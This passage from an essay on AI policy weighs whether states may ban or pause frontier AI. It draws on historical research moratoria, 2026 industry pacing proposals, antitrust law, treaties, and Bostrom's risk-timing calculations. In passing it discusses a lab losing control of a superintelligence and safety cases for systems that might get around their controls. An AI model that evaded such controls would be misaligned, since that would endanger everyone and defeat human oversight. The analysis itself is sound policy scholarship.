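Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) make a similar argument about AI in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. They claim that the right to life already obliges states to regulate the risk of human extinction, even though scientists disagree about how likely it is. They rely on the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty does not justify postponing action against serious and irreversible harm. They admit that lawyers still dispute exactly what the principle requires.

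In Istanbul the experts had identified a particular gas in a particular tip, whereas the danger from superintelligence is still largely a forecast. The principle is also hard to apply when every option carries danger. Sunstein himself has argued that a strong version of it would forbid every option, and a cancer patient could say that delaying AI threatens her with irreversible harm too. The duty to protect life therefore supports a duty to examine and regulate the risk, but doesn't settle whether the state must ban anything.

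### People who live abroad

About 96% of the world's people live outside the United States. Foreigners cannot vote for Congress, but they would be most of the patients who died waiting if an American ban delayed a cure. They would also be most of the victims if an American laboratory lost control of a superintelligence.

Abizadeh argues that a state owes a say to everyone it coerces, though Miller disputes this for border controls. Abizadeh's principle would help a foreign developer whom American officials threatened, but not a foreign patient. A broader principle gives a say to everyone a decision affects. The political theorist Robert Goodin points out that nearly every decision might affect nearly anyone, so under this principle nearly everyone would get a vote on nearly everything. Thomas Nagel thinks that full standards of justice apply only among people who live under the same state,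 but he accepts that we have basic humanitarian duties to everyone. Even on his view, it would be hard to justify disregarding the death of a woman in Kenya because she isn't American.

People abroad have no vote on a ban, but they haven't agreed to the risk from an American training run either, so opponents can't count the lack of foreign consent only against the ban. International law already recognises, in some cases, a duty not to harm people in other countries. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, a tribunal held Canada responsible in 1941 for fumes from a smelter in British Columbia that had damaged crops and trees in Washington State.

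A government's own interests might lead it to protect foreigners too, since an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten everyone. Roussel and colleagues model two rival states that each choose to race or to pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a safe victory is worth 1, and a catastrophe means a loss of *C* for both states. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with the model's uncertainty parameter at 0.1, their formulas imply that a state should pause if *C* is above about 1.6 when its rival pauses, or above about 8.9 when its rival races. So fear of catastrophe can give even a selfish government reason to stop, especially if others will. But the model includes only the two states, and omits the people in other countries who would die in a catastrophe or lose a cure if both states paused.

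A state that can't give these people a vote can at least give them reasons they could accept. The danger of extinction is such a reason, because it threatens the woman in Kenya as much as anyone in Washington. Other popular reasons don't meet that standard. In the October poll, about eight in ten Americans said it was highly important for the government to protect the country's workers from the effects of AI. That might persuade a truck driver in Minnesota to support a ban, but it doesn't justify the ban to a foreign patient who would die as a result. President Trump's reason for not slowing down, that China would gain an advantage, also doesn't justify that choice to foreigners whom an American system would endanger.

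## Arrangements between refusal and prohibition

Suppose ten laboratories could each build the cancer model and one declines. Patients lose only what that laboratory would have done better or sooner than the other nine. Now suppose all ten agree with each other to decline. No developer has grounds for complaint, because each consented, nobody threatened them and they keep their own chips. But patients are about as badly off as they would be under a ban. Whether anyone else remains free and able to build therefore matters mostly to patients.

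Penalties and consent matter mostly to developers. If only three of the ten join the pact, and each puts down a deposit that it forfeits if it trains the model, the other seven carry on and patients lose little. A member that regrets joining has a weak complaint about its deposit because it accepted the terms, but a laboratory forced to pay without joining would have a strong one, even if patients were no worse off.

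Ownership matters to both groups. A government that takes back a supercomputer it lent to laboratories is ending its own help, like McMahan's donor. A government that disconnects a supercomputer a laboratory bought for itself can't claim to be doing this, even though patients lose the same cure in either case.

Real arrangements usually change several of these features at once. American biologists tried most of the possibilities in about three years during the 1970s.

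### Recombinant DNA

By 1973 biologists could join DNA from one organism to DNA from another, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, but other laboratories were still free to do such work.

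In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking scientists around the world to defer two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. Nobody had to comply, and a laboratory that went ahead risked only its colleagues' disapproval. Laboratories generally complied, perhaps because the signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had helped invent the technique and were giving up experiments of their own. Still, a junior scientist who hoped one of the signatories would hire him may not have felt entirely free to refuse.

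In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to replace the moratorium with precautions that grew stricter with the estimated danger of an experiment. Most experiments could resume, though a few of the most dangerous would have to wait. People who lived near the laboratories had no part in writing these rules, although researchers who would work under them did. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists were making public policy in private.

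The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, turned the recommendations into detailed guidelines in June 1976. A researcher who broke them could lose her grant, while companies that took no NIH money could ignore them. The government was withholding only its own support, though university biologists had few other sources of money. In 1977 a group in San Francisco cloned the rat insulin gene using a carrier molecule that NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved carrier.

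Harvard was planning a laboratory for moderately risky experiments, which the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, Alfred Vellucci, opposed. In July 1976 the city council asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on the riskier work, and later extended it. This was formally a request, but the universities complied knowing that the council could pass a law instead. The council passed one in February 1977, after a panel of residents had studied the question. The law allowed Harvard's experiments under the federal rules and some extra safeguards, but banned the most dangerous kind in the city, for private companies as well as universities.

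The best-known delay was in insulin research. Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard wanted to make insulin in bacteria, but during the Cambridge moratorium group member Lydia Villa-Komaroff had to take her experiments to a laboratory in New York State. The group succeeded with rat insulin in 1978, after she had returned. Work on the human gene required the highest level of containment under the federal guidelines, so in September 1978 Gilbert's team took it to a British military laboratory, where stray rat DNA spoiled the experiment. By then, scientists at the Californian company Genentech and the City of Hope hospital had made human insulin in bacteria. They had built the gene chemically, which the guidelines did not restrict in the same way.

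Genentech's insulin reached American patients after it was approved in 1982, and until then most diabetics could use insulin from pigs and cattle. The Cambridge moratorium hindered researchers who might have helped these patients, but it didn't prevent others from helping them, because it applied only within the city. A national criminal ban on all recombinant DNA work would have stopped Genentech too.

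None of the feared epidemics occurred, and NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1979. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regard it as a mistake. He was judging with hindsight, but the episode shows that researchers who voluntarily hold back can overestimate a danger.

### A funder that stops paying

In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more deadly or more contagious in mammals. It also asked scientists who already had grants for this "gain-of-function" research to pause. The decision affected 21 projects, but NIH later exempted 10 of them. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for such grants.

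Nobody faced prison, and a scientist with private money could carry on. The government therefore looks like the donor on McMahan's account, at least for projects that had not yet begun. One might object that the government did not own the money as the donor owns his income. Taxpayers, some of them patients, had provided it, and the LessWrong critic conceded that people may have a right to research the public has paid for.

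Every research budget leaves good projects unfunded, and each of those projects would have had beneficiaries. Patients can ask officials to choose fairly and for good reasons, which is a weaker claim than asking them to fund a particular project. Their complaint is stronger when officials stop a project halfway, especially if private funders stayed out because the government was paying.

A similar pause would hardly touch the leading AI developers, which mostly pay for their own training runs.

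### The letter, the essay and the accord

The AI employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026 gave up much less than Berg and his colleagues had. More than 1,200 people at the leading companies, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not call for a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*), and signing did not commit them to delay anything. OpenAI supported the idea as a company, but said only that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

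In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models (Amodei, 2026). He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He committed Anthropic only to the first step, which makes a slowdown easier to check but doesn't itself slow development.

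Anthropic later postponed the start of pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model from November to January 2027 to improve security and alignment, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model in research on that model's successor. Patients lose at most a few weeks of one company's progress from these delays, which do not restrict its rivals.

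Between these two announcements, on 29 September, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* explains that each company is to set up internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee, but that nobody can enforce this. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the signatories named no common auditor and no single method of testing. None of them agreed to delay or withhold a model. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Patients lose nothing under such an agreement, but it may do little to protect the healthy student.

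### When a pact becomes obstruction

Amodei's second step could be worse for patients. *Coordinated Pausing* describes an earlier version of the idea. A developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities would pause the relevant work and notify its competitors, who would pause too. They might pause because of public pressure, a contract or a legal duty. In a survey cited in the paper, 93% of 51 experts agreed that a laboratory should pause if it detects sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but that doesn't establish whether its competitors should pause too.

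A pact among AI companies becomes joint obstruction when it holds back a member that would otherwise have built the system. Suppose two lifeguards see a swimmer in trouble. One offers to stay on the beach if the other does, and she agrees. If neither would have gone in anyway, their agreement makes no difference to the swimmer. If she would have gone in alone, he has not only stayed out himself but also used his promise to talk her out of a rescue.

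A pact can also obstruct outsiders. The chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, signed the White House accord. If Nvidia joined a pacing pact and refused to supply companies that stayed out, the pact would hinder those companies as well as limit its members' own work.

Obstruction may still be justified, as it was when the officer stopped Foot's jeep. A company that wants to stop a dangerous project but fears its rivals will continue needs an agreement of this kind.

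American competition law is less permissive. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, says a court could treat a pacing pact as an agreement among competitors to restrict output. If restricting output were its sole purpose, the pact would be illegal however good its members' reasons. In one case the guide cites, lawyers in Washington, D.C., who defended poor clients agreed to take no new cases until the city paid them more. Each could have refused alone, but in 1990 the Supreme Court held their joint refusal illegal. In another, decided in 1978, a society of engineers defended its rule against competitive bidding by arguing that cheap bids led to unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous.

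The lawyers and engineers stood to earn more from their agreements, so a sincere safety pact might be morally better than either of theirs. But companies that pause together might also profit if they can keep selling their old models without having to improve them. Holland & Knight suggest that a court would view companies more favorably if they invested jointly in safety research while each decided its own timetable. Patients should also prefer this arrangement, since any company that thought its system safe could still build it.

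Amodei acknowledges the antitrust problem and suggests government mediation or a waiver. A waiver would allow developers to make a pact without forcing any of them to join. The government would share some responsibility for what patients lost, much as a beach manager would for approving the lifeguards' agreement.

### Holding back before a law arrives

ABP Live's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord* quotes Trump as saying of the companies after the White House meeting that "they have to self-police". The signatories also left open the possibility of turning the accord into law. The accord still doesn't meet Nozick's conditions for coercion, because the companies had little to fear from Trump, who had refused to slow AI down, and they gave up little.

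The Cambridge council's request is a harder case, because Harvard had good reason to expect a ban if it refused. A senator might similarly tell a laboratory to shelve the cancer model or face a bill outlawing it. If he has the votes and a good case, his warning at least gives the laboratory a chance to set the terms of its own restraint. But without the votes, he may still get the effect of a ban that the legislature would not have passed.

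The Supreme Court dealt with informal threats of this kind in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. One distributor stopped selling the listed books. The Court held that he had not done so voluntarily, even though the commission had no power to ban anything.

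The patients' complaint against the senator depends on what the laboratory would have done without the threat. He is partly responsible for their loss if it would have finished the model, for the reason Hart and Honoré give about people who act under pressure, but not if it would have shelved the model anyway. Anthropic's six-week delay looks voluntary by this test, since no American law required it and the company gave its own safety reasons. Anthropic was also asking for a law at the time, but that doesn't show that it delayed out of fear of one.

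### Asking the state to stop one's rivals

Amodei called on governments to make other frontier companies match his first commitment. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation that would go much further. It would let officials block the training or release of unsafe models, and would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Representative Casar replied that laws were better than blog posts and that Congress should pass his ban.

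A company that delays its own model withholds only its own help, but if it lobbies for a law, it is trying to get the state to stop other people's help too. It can't justify the lobbying by pointing to its own delay. The legislature makes its own decision, so it bears most of the responsibility for the law unless the company misled it. But the company still bears some responsibility if it knew that there was no danger to justify the law.

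The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* alleges that expensive rules would suit Anthropic because new companies couldn't afford them. American law tolerates even openly selfish lobbying. In 1961, the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act, the main antitrust statute, did not apply to the railroads' campaign for laws that would hurt their competitors in trucking. The ruling protects citizens' freedom to petition their government and does not imply approval of the railroads' conduct.

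A self-interested motive isn't enough to condemn the proposal. Anthropic's reasoning that it is dangerous for one company to pause alone supports a common rule. The rules would also bind Anthropic itself, and they would cover only companies at or near the frontier. A start-up with a small model would be exempt, but the rules would apply to it just as it began to compete. A 90-day wait is also less of a burden for a company that is already ahead.

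Anthropic's other requests are more one-sided. Willison (2026) notes that it has called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another developer's model, but denies ever advocating a ban on open-weight models. A rule against distillation places almost no burden on the leading developer, which has no better model to copy. Anthropic can defend such a rule on the same grounds as trade secret protection, but those grounds would not justify banning rivals that had developed their models independently.

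### Licences, chips and states that never agreed

The table compares these arrangements with three others that rely on state power.

| Arrangement | Can others still build? | Penalty | Who owns what is held back? | Did those bound agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists' moratorium, 1974 | Yes | Colleagues' disapproval | The laboratories | Signatories did; others only received a request |
| Federal funding conditions, 1976 | Yes, without NIH money | Loss of a grant | The state | Yes, by taking a grant |
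| Cambridge moratorium, 1976 | Yes, outside the city | None, but a law was possible | The universities | They complied with a request |
| Gain-of-function pause, 2014–17 | Yes, with other money | Loss of funding | The state | No |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Yes | None | Nothing held back | Binds nobody |
| White House accord | Yes | None | Nothing held back | Yes, six companies |
| Pact among all leading developers | In law, though few are able | Whatever the members set | The developers | Yes |
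| Licensing | Only with a licence | Fines or prison | The developers | No, except through elections |
| Chip export controls | Yes, with other chips | Punishment for the seller | The chip makers | No |
| Treaty enforced against non-members | Not if it works | Sanctions or force | The non-member's developers | No |

Licensing schemes differ in what happens while officials are deciding. Under the charter system in the Sanders–Casar bill, a company must wait for approval, so a slow decision hurts patients who could have benefited from the model. Amodei seems to want companies to go ahead after the required tests unless an authority stops them, which exposes everyone to any dangers the tests missed. Both systems might eventually block the same models.

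Amodei also supports restrictions on sending advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Export controls stop a company from selling chips that it owns and is willing to sell, so they are closer to a prohibition than to a refusal to help foreigners, though a government might describe them as the latter. A country that can't buy the chips can still make its own, so the harm depends on how long that takes. Chips can be used for drug discovery or weapons, and the controls usually stop both.

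A treaty to limit AI everywhere would have to deal with states that refuse to join, because under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state without its consent. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett (not the Barnett who argues against delay) describes a regime in which states would prohibit training above a set amount of computing power, gather large clusters of chips into monitored data centres and restrict research that would undermine the limit. Existing models would stay in use, so patients would keep any help they already get from them. If a few states refused to have their chips tracked, he thinks diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might be enough to manage them.

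Restricting trade with a state outside an AI treaty needs a very different justification from attacking it. Members of the 1987 Montreal Protocol agreed to restrict trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries outside it, and so closed their own markets to those countries. Refusing to sell chips to a state outside an AI treaty would be similar. Bombing its data centre would kill the people working there, which would count as doing harm on every account of what doing harm is. An attacker would need strong evidence that the data centre was about to endanger others, and its owner's failure to sign the treaty would not be evidence of that.

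The officer on Foot's road didn't need the driver's consent to stop him, but she also wasn't competing with him to reach the beach. A coalition that forbids others to train powerful models while it stays ahead can be accused of protecting its own lead. China's *Global Times*, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, charges that Amodei's plan is meant to curb China and preserve an American monopoly. Such a coalition would find it difficult to reassure its rivals. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) point out that a state could promise not to use powerful AI against its rivals and then break the promise once it had the power, because it might gain more than it lost.

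Two proposals address this problem. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* would give the authority to restrict dangerous systems to a body whose legitimacy extends beyond any one coalition. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, proposes pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer is serious, and then negotiating. He would try to slow China down only if it seemed determined to race regardless. Berg's approach in 1974 was similar in that the scientists who asked others to stop had already stopped themselves. A state that refused such an offer would have less reason to complain about being denied chips than one that had never received it, but its patients would have had no more say in the refusal than in the treaty.

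## Who must justify what, and how strongly

Barnett thinks anyone who wants to slow AI down has to make the case for doing so. The Statement on Superintelligence puts the burden on those who want to proceed, since it would let nobody begin until scientists broadly agree that the work is safe. When the evidence is poor, whoever has to make the case will usually lose, so two people who agree about the danger can still disagree about a ban. Premise 4 doesn't settle who has to make the case. Under it, doing harm needs more justification than allowing it, but the premise doesn't specify how much more, or whether developers have to justify anything themselves.

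### The presumption in favour of liberty

The philosopher Stanley Benn imagined a man, Alan, splitting pebbles on a public beach. If a stranger, Betty, asks him to justify himself, he can ignore her. But if she handcuffs him to make him stop, she owes him a justification, even though he never gave her one for splitting the pebbles.

Gerald Gaus held that freedom is the starting point and that anyone who limits it, especially by coercion, must give reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the Fundamental Liberal Principle. Joel Feinberg, who wrote a four-volume study of the moral limits of the criminal law, agreed. *Counting the Dragon's Teeth and Claws* quotes him as placing the burden of proof on "whoever advocates legal coercion".

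The entry *Liberty, Presumption of* explains that under this presumption a person may act without first showing that there is no good reason not to. A practical argument for this is that someone who wants to split pebbles could never rule out every possible objection, while someone who wants to stop him needs only one good objection.

*How not to argue for the presumption of liberty* objects that Benn's example shows very little. If we describe a case so that only one moral concern is relevant, the presumption will favour that concern. On Benn's beach, the only thing at stake is Alan's freedom. Suppose instead that Alan is hammering on old artillery shells that have washed ashore, and Betty's children are playing nearby. Betty can now reasonably ask him to justify what he is doing, and he should stop until he can.

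A contributor to Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2018) doubts that liberty as such is the default in any society, though particular liberties have strong presumptions in their favour. This fits American law, which strongly protects criticism of the president but not the sale of untested drugs. It also fits the views of nineteenth-century classical liberal economists, most of whom supported professional licensing and health, safety and fire regulations, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liberalism* (1996). They evidently thought the state could justify such rules without waiting for a particular harm to occur.

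Feinberg's essay *The Interest in Liberty on the Scales* treats it as almost beyond dispute that preventing an unreasonable risk to other people is always a relevant reason for a prohibition. But in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, he opposed laws against private sex between consenting adults, partly because the participants have usually accepted any risk to themselves.

Joel Feinberg's *Harm to Others* (1984) argues that the state may forbid conduct at a lower probability of harm when the harm would be graver, and that it is reasonable to accept more risk when the conduct is more valuable. Both rules apply to superintelligence, which might kill everyone or cure most diseases, so the presumption in favor of liberty can't settle by itself whether the state may prohibit its development.

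The strength of the justification a state needs also depends on the form of the restriction. In *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Richard Arneson notes that governments limit liberty through court injunctions and taxes as well as criminal law. A heavy tax on AI chips would therefore need a justification, but a criminal ban would need a stronger one, because it threatens violators with prison and officially condemns them.

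### Making the developer go first

In September 1960 an American company applied to the FDA to sell the sedative thalidomide. Under the law then, a new drug could go on sale if the agency didn't object within 60 days. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly found the evidence of safety inadequate and asked for more. Late in 1961, doctors abroad connected the drug with severe birth defects, which eventually affected more than 10,000 children worldwide.

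Frances Kelsey of the FDA could refuse to approve thalidomide without proving it was dangerous, because the company hadn't shown it was safe. Until 1962, a drug was approved automatically if the agency didn't act in time. Congress ended that, so a drug without enough evidence now stays off the market even if the agency does nothing.

Some industries make operators produce a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain introduced this requirement for offshore oil platforms after a fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. Joshua Clymer and colleagues adapted the idea to AI in *Safety Cases* (2024). A developer might argue that its system isn't capable of causing a catastrophe, that its controls would prevent one, or that the system would behave well even if it could get around the controls. It might also rely on the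 judgement of other AI systems that have proved trustworthy. The first argument is usually the easiest to support, but it stops working as systems improve.

A safety case can be worthless if the people writing it have already decided that the system is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed the plane must be safe after so many years of flying. An AI company with billions of dollars at stake may make the same mistake, so somebody outside the company needs to examine its safety case.

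Requiring developers to prove that their work is safe can also be unfair, because nobody can show that a chemistry program will never contribute to a disaster. A reasonable rule would apply only where there are credible grounds for fearing grave harm to others, and would require the developer to show that the risk is acceptably low rather than zero.

### Why both burdens can apply

A state that requires a driving test must justify the test to the people it keeps off the road, which it can do by pointing out that untrained drivers kill people. After that, each learner has to show that she can drive, and the examiner doesn't have to prove that she will crash.

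The two burdens don't conflict, because different people owe them to different people. A legislature must justify to developers why it threatens them with punishment, and to patients why it blocks work that could save them. A developer must justify her work to anyone it endangers without their consent. To restrict AI training, the legislature needs good evidence that systems of a certain kind could cause grave harm, but it doesn't need to prove that Neil's system will. Neil must then show that his system is safe enough. Joan doesn't have to show this for her chemistry software, because the state has no credible reason to fear it.

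This reasoning supports licensing more directly than it supports a ban. Kelsey's agency would have approved thalidomide if the company had produced good evidence of its safety, whereas no evidence could win approval under a flat ban. To justify a ban, the legislature would have to show that nobody can currently make an adequate case for safety, or that examiners couldn't tell a good case from a bad one. Either may be true of superintelligence, since no one has tested a system more capable than the people testing it. But both could stop being true, which is a reason to be more suspicious of a permanent ban than of a temporary one.

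### Bostrom's calculation

To know how strong the state's reasons must be, we need to estimate what people lose by waiting. Bostrom tries to do this in the paper that started the LessWrong exchange. He considers only people alive now, and at first only how long they live. He assumes that without superintelligence they would live another 40 years on average, and that if superintelligence goes badly they would all die at once. If it goes well, he assumes their risk of death would fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

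Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. If *x* is the chance of catastrophe, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. Most of this result comes from the figure of 1,400 years. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to the average person's life, the limit falls to 33%.

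A more realistic choice is when to launch. Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but people keep dying in the meantime. In Bostrom's model, 2.5% of people die each year before the launch, and safety work reduces the remaining risk of catastrophe by a fixed percentage each year. Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of safety work improves people's chances more than a year of ordinary deaths reduces them. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, his formula implies launching once the risk has fallen to about 19%, however high it was initially. If safety work removes half the remaining risk each year, it implies waiting until the risk is about 3%.

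Bostrom then adds three considerations one at a time. He discounts future years by 3% annually, assumes life after a successful launch is twice as good, and gives less weight to each extra year in an already long life. The table shows the best waiting time in each model if safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year.

| Model | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
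| Length of life only | Launch at once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With discounting | Launch at once | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| And better lives afterwards | Launch at once | Launch at once | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| And less weight on later years | Launch at once | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

In a further version, safety research speeds up once a finished system exists, because researchers can test it directly. The best plan is then often to reach that stage quickly and pause for a few months or years before releasing the system widely. When researchers can also test how dangerous the system is, Bostrom recommends launching early if it keeps passing and later if it keeps failing.

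He also notes that people who are old, ill or poor generally gain more from an early launch than people who are young and comfortable. If a government gives extra weight to the worst off, as many people think it should, the best launch date is usually earlier.

A late pause is better in some models of AI development, but an early one is better in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). There, a laboratory that pauses keeps a partly developed AI model, which may itself be dangerous, and can catch up afterwards because computing power has kept growing. In the paper's main scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the measure of accumulated danger while the laboratory waits, but prevents 0.201 later. A pause that starts after about month 13 increases the total danger. These results assume that the danger of each advance grows only in proportion to the speed of development.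 If it grows faster, rushing to catch up could cancel the benefit of an early pause.

### What the calculation leaves out

The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom ignores future generations and considers people's well-being while mostly ignoring their preferences. He suspects that few ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of extinction in exchange for a thousand-year life. He also objects that Bostrom doesn't mention consent, and thinks developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence.

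Bostrom acknowledged that he was setting future generations aside, that readers shouldn't fixate on his numbers, and that the paper doesn't by itself support any policy. But counting future people makes a large difference. An earlier model that included humanity's long-term prospects, Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), found that risks of a few per cent might be a rational gamble for humanity. That figure is surprisingly high, but far below 97%. Binder also found that people who cared only about their own survival should accept larger risks, which is a reason not to leave the decision to whoever runs a laboratory.

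Another difficulty comes from a footnote where Bostrom allows the chance of catastrophe to stand for the expected *share* of people who die. His simplest calculation therefore also favours a launch that would certainly kill 96% of humanity and give the survivors 1,400 years each. Almost everyone would find this monstrous. A defender could reasonably reply that killing people for the survivors' benefit is different from letting a risky technology go ahead, but the calculation doesn't distinguish between ways of bringing about deaths.

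The result also depends on there being no other way to live much longer, because patients lose less under a ban if ordinary medicine can achieve more. Bostrom accepts that if we expected the rate of age-related decline to fall by 90% within five years without superintelligence, it might make sense to wait as long as 50 years.

Most importantly for the five-step argument, Bostrom compares outcomes and doesn't address who may coerce whom. Showing that an early launch would be best for most people wouldn't entitle a developer to launch, just as a doctor may not operate on someone who refuses. Showing that a delay would be best wouldn't by itself entitle a state to imprison the developer either, just as a relative who thinks an operation too risky may not lock up the surgeon. Sunstein and Vermeule might accept outcomes as the test of what governments may do, but few people would accept that test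 for laboratories.

### How much risk a ban must remove

A purely illustrative calculation shows what premise 4 adds. Bostrom puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 124 million over two years. Suppose that advanced AI would have prevented 5% of those deaths, and that a two-year ban stops it from doing so. About 6.2 million people then die because of the ban.

About 8.2 billion people are alive, so cutting the chance of everyone dying by one percentage point saves 82 million lives on average. The ban breaks even if it cuts that chance by 6.2 million ÷ 8.2 billion, or about 0.076 percentage points.

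If blocking a rescue counts ten times as much as allowing the same death, the ban has to cut the chance by ten times as much, about 0.76 points. But a developer who exposes people to a lethal risk also does more than allow harm. If deaths from imposing that risk also count ten times as much, the weights cancel out and the required cut returns to 0.076 points. If only those deaths get the extra weight, it falls to about 0.0076 points.

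| What counts ten times as much | Cut in the chance of everyone dying at which the ban breaks even |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.076 percentage points |
| Blocking a rescue | 0.76 points |
| Blocking a rescue and imposing a risk | 0.076 points |
| Imposing a risk | 0.0076 points |

Roussel and colleagues put the typical median forecast of human extinction from superintelligence at around 5%. If that forecast is right, a ban that removed about a sixth of the danger would break even on the second row, which is the least favourable to a ban. So even if premise 4 is true and strongly favours developers, it may not defeat the case for a ban that works.

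The assumption that AI would prevent 5% of deaths affects the figures in the table at least as much as the moral weights do. If AI would have prevented half of all deaths in those two years, every figure would be ten times as high, and the second row would become 7.6 points. Counting years of life instead of lives lowers the figures, because many people who die in an ordinary year are old. If a cure would give each patient ten more years, while the average person would lose forty in a catastrophe, every figure should be divided by four. Counting future generations would lower the figures further.

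It isn't obvious that a state should give extra weight to risks that developers impose. If Mogensen is right that we have no extra reason to prevent a death merely because somebody would wrongfully cause it, the state should use the second row. The case of the officer who stops Foot's jeep suggests a lower figure.

### Whether duties are multipliers

Many people who accept the doctrine of doing and allowing would reject this calculation altogether. If killing counted ten times as much as letting die, Foot's driver would have to stop for the man on the road when five people were drowning, but could run him over to save eleven. Hardly anyone who thinks the driver must stop for the man believes that saving eleven would make it permissible to run him over. For Quinn, the man's body is his own, and it doesn't become available to the rescuers just because enough people need saving.

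Some philosophers accept that saving enough lives, perhaps thousands or millions, can override a duty not to kill. Even they don't think the number of lives that must be saved rises steadily with each person killed. A single multiplier would also have to apply to very different cases. Taking a net from under a jumper seems much worse than stopping research that might have led to a drug, although both block a rescue.

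Even if we give up multipliers, we still need a rule about risk. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised this problem in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). If it is always wrong to kill an innocent person, we still have to decide whether an act with a 1% chance of killing one is allowed. If any chance is too much, nobody may drive. But if a 1% chance is acceptable, a hundred people could each act permissibly and together be more likely than not to kill someone. The same could happen with a hundred training runs, which is a good reason for one authority to limit the total risk.

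Someone who rejects multipliers could ask whether the developer would be entitled to impose the risk at all. Ruth would not be entitled to impose it, so her patients' loss is a reason to help them in some other way rather than to let her continue. Joan would be entitled to, so the state needs a strong reason to stop her. This approach seems closer to how people think about such cases than the table is. The arithmetic is still useful for checking one-sided arguments, because anyone who gives extra weight to blocked rescues has to explain why imposed risks shouldn't get extra weight too.

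### What would make a ban easier to justify

A ban is easier to defend if nothing less coercive would work. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up its lead on safety work, because this needs no enforcement and ends when a competitor catches up. In the baseline of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the leader can pause for 12 months before a follower overtakes it. That figure mostly reflects the paper's assumption about how fast the follower catches up, and Bostrom estimates that actual leads are a few months. If the necessary safety work would take two years, a pause by one firm would be too short. A licensing system might allow enough time, but Bostrom warns that sufficiently precise safety standards could be hard to write.

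The time gained by a pause also has to be useful. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* shows that, if computing power isn't growing, a pause in which nobody learns anything only prolongs people's exposure to existing systems. A legislature that bans training should therefore allow safety research on existing models, and preferably pay for it.

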